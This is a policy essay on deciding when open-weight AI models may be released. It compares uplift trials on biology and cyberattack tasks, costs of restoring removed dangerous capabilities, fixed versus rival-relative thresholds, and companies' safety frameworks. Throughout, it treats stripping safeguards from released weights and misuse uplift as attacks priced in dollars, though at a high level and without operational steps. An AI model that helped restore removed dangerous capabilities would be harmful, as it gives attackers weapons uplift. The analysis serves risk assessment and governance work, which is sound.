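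For one of the eight problem sets, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. People without a model scored 0.58 on average, and people with one scored 0.53. The researchers suspect that with the paper in hand, participants mainly had to read rather than search. This is weak evidence, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, it suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding and combining the right sources. Jasper Götting of SecureBio makes a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasting typing one question with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Web search is a much closer substitute for a model if an attacker already knows where to look.

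### Cyberattacks and newer models

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of similar size for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

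Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up requests. Someone with a restored open-weight model would not have this problem, so this trial may understate the value of restoration. Hong and colleagues had switched the classifiers off, so their trial is closer to an attacker's situation in that respect.

AISI has reported stronger effects in biology. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. That could be true even if about as many novices would succeed without one, as in Hong and colleagues' trial.

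For models released in 2026, the evidence is again about written plans. Anthropic ran two uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. An outside summary, *RSP Evaluations*, gives average scores in the virology trial of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Plans written with its help had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The higher score is a large improvement over web search, but a plan with four critical failures probably doesn't work. The participants were trained biologists, so the result provides little evidence about novices. It may provide more about the attackers who matter most, since people with some training can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

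Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer who cites it in late 2026 to show that a new model adds little to web search is relying on evidence from models more than a year old.

### From success rates to a cost

If people with an unrestricted model do no better than people with a search engine, an attacker gains nothing by restoring the capability, even if *R* is ten dollars, or by using a restored copy that somebody else has published. This is the strongest form of the comparison test because the developer doesn't have to show that the safeguard is hard to remove. It requires good evidence that the model's advantage over search is very small, though, and failing to find a large advantage in a trial isn't enough.

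When the model does help, the success rates can be turned into money. Suppose that each attempt at some task costs an attacker $10,000 in materials and time, and that 5% of attempts succeed with web search alone (both figures are invented). If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 20 of them on average, so

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate = $10,000 ÷ 0.05 = $200,000.

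A restored model that doubled the success rate would halve this to $100,000. Restoring it would then be worthwhile for a single success if *R* were below $100,000. Comparing *R* with the full $200,000 would be a mistake, because an attacker who has restored the model still has to pay for the attempts. What has to be at least as large as the alternative is the cost of the whole route:

*R* + cost per success with the model ≥ cost per success without it.

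The table applies Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task to the invented costs.

| Success rate with the model, relative to web search | Cost per success, without *R* | Most that restoration is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (lower end of the interval) | $270,000 | nothing |
| 1.42 times (central estimate) | $141,000 | $59,000 |
| 2.62 times (upper end) | $76,000 | $124,000 |

If the restoration cost *R* is $80,000, the model passes on the central estimate but fails at the upper end. At these costs, the largest laboratory trial of its kind can't settle the comparison for any *R* below about $124,000. An attacker who wants several successes saves money each time but pays for restoration only once, so *R* must be even higher for the model to pass.

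Few attackers can afford 20 attempts. With enough money for five, the chance of at least one success is 23% with web search, 31% at the central estimate and 50% at the upper end (author's arithmetic). For such an attacker, the increase in the chance of succeeding at all is more informative than a cost per success, which is rather artificial. Where almost nobody succeeds using web search, as with the harder attacks in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, its cost per success cannot be meaningfully calculated. A model that enabled even one attempt in a hundred to succeed would then give the attacker something they could not otherwise get.

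The odds of success also depend on the number of steps. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. She concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. That is right if the help is confined to one or two steps. Raising one step's chance by a factor of 1.42, from 50% to 71%, raises the project's chance of success from 0.8% to 1.1%. But raising all seven by the same factor would raise it to 9%, more than eleven times the original chance (author's arithmetic). So far, there is little sign of help at every step. Results on the DNA task were slightly worse with models, and Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a gain of only 1.32 times for the three central tasks.

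Filtering wouldn't remove everything that helped the people in these trials. Hong and colleagues found the clearest benefit in growing cells, an ordinary laboratory skill that a filtered model could probably still explain. Restoration only adds back what the developer took out, so a trial measuring its value would need a third group using the filtered model as released. The value of restoration would be the difference between that group's results and those of the group using the restored model.

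Cost per success also leaves out how many people try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage done. A model can increase the number of attackers and attempts without changing the chance of success. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the opening questions, and think AI gave the novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a larger share of people with models than without them started each task. A developer who looks only at completion rates would miss attackers who, without a model, would have given up before starting.

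### What an expert costs

An attacker who can't do the work could pay someone who can. The wage is the easiest part of the price to estimate and may be the smallest:

cost of an expert = wage × time + cost of finding someone willing + (probability of being reported × loss if reported).

Suppose the attacker approaches qualified people one at a time. Each one agrees with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, or quietly declines. The chance that somebody reports the attacker before anybody agrees is

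*r* ÷ (*a* + *r*).

If one expert in a hundred would agree to help an attacker and four would report the approach (all figures here are invented), the attacker has an 80% chance of being reported before finding a willing expert. If being caught is equivalent to losing $500,000, the expected loss is $400,000 before wages, while six months of the expert's time might cost $60,000. The rarity of willing experts by itself has little effect on this risk. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the search would take longer but the risk would still be 80%.

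The risk of exposure continues after hiring and grows with the size of the team. Olvera notes that this kind of work has historically been done by teams with decades of experience and institutional support, so a single recruit may not be enough. If each member had an independent 5% chance of reporting the project, a team of ten would have about a 40% chance of exposure. States can lose their experts' loyalty too. Vladimir Uglev, a lead developer of the Soviet nerve agents known as Novichok, later turned against the government, according to Homeland Security Newswire's notice of his death.

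A developer who counts only the expert's $60,000 wage would therefore greatly underestimate what hiring one costs most attackers, and would pass models that ought to fail. The wage is much closer to the true cost for a state that recruits openly through its own laboratories.

A model that runs privately can be worth more to an attacker than the wages it replaces, because nobody has to agree to help and nobody can report the conversation. Transformer quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that powerful AI gives intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". Such people would have the most trouble hiring a specialist, because they have neither an institution nor a respectable reason to ask.

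The model's added value depends on whether it replaces the expert entirely. In the invented example, an attacker who no longer needs to recruit anyone saves the wages and avoids the risk of being reported, which is valued at $400,000. If the model does half of the expert's work and the attacker still needs a person for the rest, the attacker saves $30,000 in wages but runs the same risk. A small improvement in a model could therefore be worth very little to an attacker, or several hundred thousand dollars if it removes the need for the last person. Tacit knowledge matters most here, because hands-on work is the part a model is least able to take over.

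### What an expert's score can stand for

Several benchmarks compare models with human experts, but a high score doesn't necessarily make a model equivalent to a hired specialist. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts scored 22% on average and novices with models scored 28%. The latest models scored 55 to 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists. The evaluation group METR (2026) says that even OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

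But o3 was one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where access to these models did not significantly increase the number of people who finished the laboratory work. If o3's test score had meant it was as useful as a resident virologist, the 77 people who could consult it for eight weeks should have done much better than the control group.

Test conditions explain part of the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A hired expert would have months, could ask others and would be present in the lab. The score is a reasonable guide to what an hour of advice is worth, at least to someone who knows what to ask. It doesn't measure the expert's practical lab skill, or the judgement to spot a problem before anyone asks about it. Wallace and colleagues' expert baselines for gpt-oss have the same limitation.

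Advice alone may still become valuable enough to change the comparison. AISI found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments, according to Transformer. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give "operational support" on others, according to Hindustan Times. Such a model would most help an attacker with some laboratory training who can do the physical work but would otherwise need a specialist's advice. None of the laboratory results above come from people with that level of training.

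## Choosing between a fixed threshold and a comparison

A regulator with reliable prices for all four alternatives would still have to decide whether those prices should matter. A cheap alternative is a reason to allow a release under the comparison test, but it is irrelevant under a fixed threshold. Much of the disagreement is about whether the alternative will remain available at the same price for as long as the released weights circulate.

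### The case for comparing

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much open models add to a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
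5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, such as phishing, disinformation or bioweapons. Six were incomplete. Four gave no evidence on the fourth step, the marginal risk itself, and these included the studies on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Kapoor and colleagues add that a study can skip steps without being wrong. It just can't show on its own that open models make society less safe. (Nor can it show that they don't.)

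The comparison doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues tried their steps on two kinds of misuse. They judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had used other automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. But they found that open models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it on an ordinary laptop, far more easily than they could use Photoshop.

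Kapoor and colleagues based their 2024 verdict on software flaws on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Since then, two closed models from April 2026 have shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed, so anyone who wants to rely on the verdict should repeat the assessment. The rule *R* ≥ *A* also covers only part of what Kapoor and colleagues ask for, because it compares the attacker's costs and leaves out the defenders, who may be able to make a cheap capability useless.

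The argument for comparing is most persuasive when one counts the cost of safeguards to legitimate users. Once *R* exceeds *A*, a stronger safeguard no longer raises what the attacker pays, but legitimate users may still lose something. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering can affect useful capabilities, and unlearning can limit some positive uses. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters because they were simulating how people behave, toxic comments included. If the developer withholds the weights altogether, a hospital can't run the model on its own machines and has to send patients' data to somebody else. So

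net value of a safeguard = harm prevented − loss to legitimate users,

and if the safeguard prevents no harm, even a small loss makes it a bad bargain.

This conclusion depends on the safeguard preventing nothing. That requires an alternative that attackers know about and can use, that gives them the same capability, and that remains available. A closed model that reports suspicious users doesn't meet those conditions for most attackers, and web search often doesn't give them the same capability.

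In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about this approach without rejecting it. It calls marginal risk "one approach", warns that estimating it is complex and depends on context, and adds that small increases can accumulate. This caution seems reasonable given how little anyone has measured. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

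### The case for a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold does not depend on what anyone else releases. If a developer starts filtering data in January for a model due in December, a threshold of $250,000 gives it a target from the start. Under the comparison test, it has to guess what the cheapest alternative will cost in December, and a competitor's release in November could change that cost. Developers currently have no shared target of either kind. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

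A regulator can also announce a fixed threshold before anyone knows how a model will perform. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. They discuss limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, but the argument also applies to limits on restoration cost. In the comparison test, a developer that has measured *R* at $80,000 can look for an alternative that costs $79,000, and can choose the baseline that makes such an alternative easiest to find.

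A fixed threshold instead gives developers an incentive to overstate *R*. They could do this without lying, by giving their testers too little time to find a cheap attack. Koessler and colleagues describe the same problem with estimates of harm, and suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves or require companies to use outside assessors.

The third advantage appears when an alternative goes away, and it matters more when the alternative is easy to withdraw. A company can strengthen the safeguards of a closed model overnight, and police can arrest a specialist who sells their services. Open weights are much harder to withdraw. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual users, but a motivated attacker can still find a copy elsewhere. A fixed threshold therefore protects best against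 a change in *A* when the cheap alternative is a closed model or a person. If thousands of copies of another model with the same capability have already been downloaded, that alternative is likely to last about as long as the new release.

### Deriving the threshold from tolerable harm

A threshold of $1 million sounds strict, but a round number has no particular claim to be right. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators first decide how much harm is tolerable, then work back to the capabilities that would exceed it. One can derive a restoration cost in the same way, using the four terms from the risk model by Murray and colleagues:

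expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Restoration cost mainly affects the number of actors, because fewer people can afford a higher price. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work for one capability. In this example, one actor in a hundred makes an attempt each year, and each success does $100 million of damage.

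| Restoration cost | Actors who could pay it | Chance an attempt succeeds | Successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 | $100 million |
| $50,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 0.4 | $40 million |
| $250,000 | 300 | 3% | 0.09 | $9 million |
| $1 million | 60 | 5% | 0.03 | $3 million |

If society will tolerate $10 million of expected harm a year from this capability, the regulator raises *T* until the last column falls below that figure. The lowest listed cost that qualifies is $250,000. Harm falls more slowly than the number of actors because the groups that can still pay also tend to be more skilled. Raising *T* from $250,000 to $1 million removes four fifths of the actors but only two thirds of the harm.

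The right threshold depends heavily on the damage. If a success did $10 billion of damage instead of $100 million, expected harm would be $300 million a year even if restoring the capability cost $1 million. A regulator who used one sum for every capability would be too strict about some and far too lenient about others. No safeguard can make restoration cost more than training from random weights. For the worst capabilities *T* could exceed that cost, and then the only way to comply would be to keep the weights private.

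The regulator also has to divide the tolerable harm among a model's dangerous capabilities. If the limit for all misuse of a model is $10 million and the model has five such capabilities, each can be allowed only part of that sum. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

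A supporter of the comparison test would object that the table counts only harm done *through this model* and assumes that actors who can't pay give up. If they can get the capability elsewhere for $50,000, they will respond to a $250,000 threshold by using the other source, and expected harm will stay at about $40 million. The derivation therefore gives the right *T* for a world in which the other routes are closed or soon will be. It may be sensible to plan for that world, but the regulator should state that the threshold depends on this assumption.

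### How much the inputs can move it

Nobody knows the numbers in such a table well. Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI, with the partial exception of biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks limits how high the estimates can go. They ask experts for a range for each quantity instead of a single figure, and combine the ranges by simulation. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, Murray and colleagues also try out language models as estimators.

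Modest errors in two of the four inputs can move the threshold by a factor of more than 20. If actors are three times as likely to try as the table assumes, and three times as likely to succeed, expected harm is nine times higher in every row, and even a restoration cost of $1 million isn't enough to bring it below $10 million. If both likelihoods are three times lower than the table assumes, a restoration cost of $50,000 is enough.

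People also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of safety rules in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They conclude that while estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, limits on risk should inform decisions but not determine them.

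Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, draw a more practical conclusion from the same uncertainty and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. This seems right for the clear cases. If plausible estimates of *T* run from $50,000 to several million dollars, and anyone can restore a capability for $500, including data and labour, that cost is below every estimate. The derivation helps much less with a restoration cost of $300,000, which is within the range.

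Falling compute prices cause another difficulty, because a model can pass a fixed test at release and drop below the threshold later. Kapoor and colleagues priced the 3.3 million GPU-hours that Meta used to train its Llama 2 models at about $6 million, using a rental price of $1.80 an hour from February 2024. At $0.90 an hour, the same training would cost about $3 million. The compute part of a restoration cost measured in dollars falls in the same way.

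The threshold should be set in dollars rather than GPU-hours because the derivation is about who can pay. The developer then has to estimate what *R* will be several years after release. A regulator could avoid this by using GPU-hours, but more actors could afford those hours each year, so the threshold would no longer keep expected harm at the intended level.

### Measuring the increase in absolute terms

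Koessler and colleagues take a position between the two tests. When AI adds to an existing risk, they usually prefer to limit the increase rather than the total. But they want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The table of expected harm shows what goes wrong with percentages. If *H*(*x*) is the expected harm when the capability costs *x*, a release adds

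*H*(min(*R*, *A*)) − *H*(*A*).

Suppose one model lowers an attacker's cost of obtaining a capability from $50,000 to $10,000, which raises expected annual harm from $40 million to $100 million. A second model lowers the cost from $250,000 to $50,000, which raises expected annual harm from $9 million to $40 million. The first adds $60 million a year, an increase of 150%, and the second adds $31 million, an increase of about 340%. A rule that allowed increases of up to 200% would permit the more harmful release and block the other. A rule based on cost ratios would treat the two the same, because both models cut the attacker's cost by 80%.

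The comparison test allows no increase, since under the formula the increase is zero only if *R* is at least *A* (assuming that every fall in price brings in somebody new). A fixed threshold allows some harm but treats the capability as if it had no other source. A regulator could instead count the alternatives and allow a small increase. Koessler and colleagues leave open what the baseline should be, in particular whether it should include existing AI systems and, if so, whose.

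### One release, three attackers

With one threshold and one alternative, a model can end up in four positions.

| Restoration cost | Fixed test | Comparison test | What the release changes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* ≥ *T* and *R* ≥ *A* | passes | passes | Nothing now. If the alternative closes, this model still costs at least *T*. |
| *R* ≥ *T* but *R* < *A* | passes | fails | The attacker saves *A* − *R*, but still pays at least *T*. |
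| *R* < *T* but *R* ≥ *A* | fails | passes | Nothing now. If the alternative closes, this model supplies the capability for less than *T*. |
| *R* < *T* and *R* < *A* | fails | fails | The attacker saves *A* − *R* and pays less than *T*. |

The two tests disagree only in the middle rows. A release can be in different rows for different attackers, and can move between rows after the developer publishes it.

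In a hypothetical case, a developer has removed the capability for cyberattacks from an open-weight model called Heron. The threshold is $250,000, as derived above. Three kinds of attacker might want the capability back: a novice working alone, a criminal group with money and an engineer, and a state. The state wants a more advanced version than the other two do, because its staff can already do what the others need the model for. The table below shows invented costs of restoration. Its final column shows the costs a year later, when the price of compute has halved and nothing else has changed.

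| Attacker | Compute | Data | Labour | *R* at release | *R* a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $140,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $420,000 | $350,000 |
| Criminal group | $140,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | $280,000 | $210,000 |
| State | $1,500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

The novice's labour costs most because they must find and pay an engineer who won't report them. It is plausible to assume that compute prices halve, since Seger and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell about tenfold in two years.

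At release, the novice's cheapest alternative is to hire the expert from the earlier example, which costs $460,000 including the risk of exposure. The group could hire specialists through its criminal contacts for $350,000, and the state could use its own specialists for $1.6 million. During the year, a competitor publishes the weights of Osprey, a model that has the capability and whose safeguards are easy to remove. Using Osprey would cost the novice $15,000 and the group $10,000, but it isn't good enough for the state.

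| Attacker and date | *R* | *A* | Fixed test | Comparison test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, at release | $420,000 | $460,000 | passes | fails |
| Novice, a year later | $350,000 | $15,000 | passes | passes |
| Group, at release | $280,000 | $350,000 | passes | fails |
| Group, a year later | $210,000 | $10,000 | fails | passes |
| State, at release | $2,000,000 | $1,600,000 | passes | passes |
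| State, a year later | $1,250,000 | $1,600,000 | passes | fails |

Four of the six verdicts change within a year, although Heron itself hasn't changed. Two change because compute gets cheaper, which lowers the group's restoration cost below the fixed threshold and makes Heron cheaper for the state than its own specialists, whose salaries haven't fallen. The other two change because Osprey gives the novice and the group a much cheaper source, so Heron now passes the comparison test for both. Without Osprey, Heron would have failed both tests for the group by the end of the year.

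The comparison therefore depends on the type of alternative as well as its price. If the state's cheapest alternative had been to train a model from scratch, cheaper compute would have lowered both *A* and *R*, and the result might not have changed. When the alternative is a person, falling compute prices lower only *R* and so steadily favour restoration.

### What the verdicts mean for each attacker

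Suppose the novice has $20,000. At release, Heron fails the comparison test for the novice, but this makes no practical difference because they can afford neither $420,000 nor $460,000. A year later they can afford Osprey, so they become dangerous in the same year that Heron's result changes from "fails" to "passes". The new result is correct about Heron, which adds nothing once Osprey is available, but a newspaper reader who learned that Heron had "passed" might easily take it as good news.

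The fixed test has its own weakness with novices. It passes Heron at both dates because restoring it alone would cost a novice so much. But if the criminal group shared its restored copy, as Tse and colleagues warn can happen, the novice's *R* would fall to a few thousand dollars and Heron would fail both tests. A regulator who expects sharing should therefore use the group's restoration cost for novices too.

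Neither verdict matters much for the state. It can pay any threshold a regulator is likely to set, so Heron's pass on the fixed test doesn't prevent the state from getting the capability. Heron's failure on the comparison test a year later means that it saves the state $350,000, which probably won't affect whether the state attacks anyone. The likely harm from a state depends more on its intentions and on whether the model gives it a capability it couldn't otherwise get in time.

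Both tests are most informative about the group, because it has enough money to use the model but not so much that the price is irrelevant. At release, Heron saves the group $70,000, lowering the price from $350,000 to $280,000. By interpolation from the table of expected harm, this adds about $1.3 million of expected harm a year. That increase is significant, but small compared with the $10 million that the regulator was prepared to tolerate.

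Compute prices would keep falling after the first year. If they halved every year, the group's restoration cost would be $175,000 after two years and would then approach $140,000, the cost of data and labour. For the restoration cost to stay above $250,000 for three years, the compute would have to cost $880,000 at release instead of $140,000, which would bring *R* to just over $1 million. A safeguard that makes the attacker collect rare data would last longer than one that only adds GPU time, unless somebody publishes the data or AI systems become able to collect it.

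### What a combined rule would require

Other industries often use two limits instead of one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, many regulators require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

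Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models has a similar structure. It calls for suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line", allowing full release if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has altered the model, and restricting or staging releases in between. Separately, the comparison with existing models determines how much testing and monitoring a release needs. The framework does not give a restoration cost, but someone could derive one from these rules.

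A regulator might refuse any release with a restoration cost below $50,000, whatever the alternatives, and allow any above $1 million. Between those limits, it would compare the release with the alternatives and allow it if it added only a small amount of expected harm, say up to $2 million a year. Heron's restoration cost for the group is in this middle range. At release, Heron adds about $1.3 million of expected harm a year, so it passes. A year later, if Osprey has not appeared, Heron's restoration cost has fallen to $210,000 and the added harm has risen to about $3.7 million a year, so it fails.

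The regulator can't act on that second result, because the weights are already public. It would therefore have to apply a combined rule at release, using a forecast of compute prices to cover the whole period in which the model is likely to be useful to attackers. If the rule covered even two years, Heron would fail unless the developer could count on a competitor releasing something like Osprey. Such a release is unreliable, and the developer would be using harm that hadn't happened yet to justify releasing its own model.

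The rule would also need to define which alternatives count. If Osprey is already available as open weights when the developer applies, and testers have confirmed that it gives the group the same capability, it should count, because nobody can withdraw it. If Osprey is a closed model with weak safeguards, its owner could fix them next month. The safer course is to leave it out and use the $350,000 specialists as the alternative. (They could disappear too, of course, but that is less likely to happen to all of them at once.)

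The limits and the allowance need to be public before testing starts, along with the estimates of actors, attempts and damage behind them, so that others can dispute those estimates. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, because the choice involves questions like how much a life is worth. The rule would have to specify the attacker and the level of capability, and the regulator would need independent testers to measure *R*. The measured cost should exceed the limit by a margin, because someone may later find a better attack.

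Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. Under a rule that compares costs, developers also need to retest when a new alternative appears and when compute prices fall faster than forecast. They can't recall a released model, but new results can change the decision about the next one and show defenders that an old safeguard has become cheap to undo.

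If a model fails, the developer could still give vetted researchers access to it, or host the model itself while working on the safeguard. Tse and colleagues recommend these intermediate steps for models in their middle zone. Heron's developer could take one of them while widening its data filter, which had removed some data that is easy to find, and then measure whether the group's restoration cost had risen enough to last.

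## What happens when every developer compares itself with the others

Many of the alternatives to an AI model are other AI models, whose developers may be running the comparison test too. If each developer decides how strong its safeguards must be by looking at the others, nobody sets the level. Several leading companies already allow themselves such comparisons, under rules that cover all kinds of safeguards on both closed and open models. For an open-weight model, the strength of a lasting safeguard is the restoration cost it creates, so a rule of "no weaker than the rival's" means *R* ≥ *A*, with the rival's model as the alternative.

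### The rules on rivals' models

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed these rules in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. Two of the six have since issued newer documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to accompany its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The rows for the other companies and the EU follow Williams and colleagues' survey.

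| Document | Baseline | May safeguards fall because of a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry; rivals' models when judging safeguards | Yes, but they must stay above the rival's |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry | No provision for it |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons; rivals' current models when weighing overall risk | Not its present protections against known chemical and biological weapons; stronger future measures may depend on rivals |
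| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other publicly available models, for security levels | Yes, for security, if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without "this particular model" | No explicit rule |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | No explicit rule |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | No explicit rule |
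| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Open models, for security | Apparently yes for security; unclear for safety |

"Security" here mainly means protecting the weights from theft. A company has less reason to guard its weights closely if anyone can download an equally capable model, which may be why the EU Code and Google DeepMind are most open to comparison on security.

OpenAI uses two different baselines. For the "High" level in biology, it compares what novices can do with a model's help to what they could do with the tools of 2021, so later releases don't change the baseline. But when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. If a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm that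 the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, but any reduction in safeguards would have to meet these conditions.

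The newer framework mainly explains how OpenAI complies with Californian and European law. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the clause on rivals presumably stayed in force. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

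Anthropic changed its approach more fundamentally. Under its May 2025 policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. If Anthropic judges that AI is creating high risk industry-wide, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about its rivals and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison played a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must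 approve the risk report.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also says that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but that it did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same, so comparison with rivals can raise a company's standards as well as lower them.

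Anthropic has promised to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes its threshold for automating AI research, only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back development until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company determined that it had met the research threshold, based on the models it expects rather than those it has. Whether the promise applies may therefore now depend mostly on its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

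### Two models that excuse each other

Suppose two developers release the open-weight models Kestrel and Plover. Restoring the same dangerous capability costs $10,000 in either model, and the cheapest way to get it without them costs $250,000. The figures in the last column come from the invented table of expected harm used earlier to derive a threshold.

| Models available | Cheapest route | Expected harm per year |
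|---|---|---|
| Neither | $250,000 | $9 million |
| Kestrel only | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Plover only | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Both | $10,000 | $100 million |

Kestrel's developer can compare it with Plover. With Plover available, *A* is $10,000, so Kestrel passes the comparison test and adds no expected harm. Plover's developer can make the same argument by comparing Plover with Kestrel. Yet the two models together add $91 million of expected harm a year. Both would fail a fixed threshold of $250,000.

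The order of release offers some protection. If Kestrel comes first, its developer can't yet cite Plover, so a careful test stops the release. But Kestrel may still get through, because its developer is in a country without such a test or because the testers missed a cheap attack. Plover then passes, and so does Kestrel's next version if it is no more capable and no cheaper to restore. The comparison test can catch the first model that is cheap to restore at a given level of capability, but if it misses that one, it lets through every later model that costs the same to restore. Williams and colleagues call this danger a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone else.

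Meta's definition creates a similar problem. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If this is read literally, neither Kestrel nor Plover could meet the definition while the other was available. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition, and Meta's staff may well read it less literally.

Courts have dealt with this kind of excuse before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions nevertheless hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that all of them helped cause.

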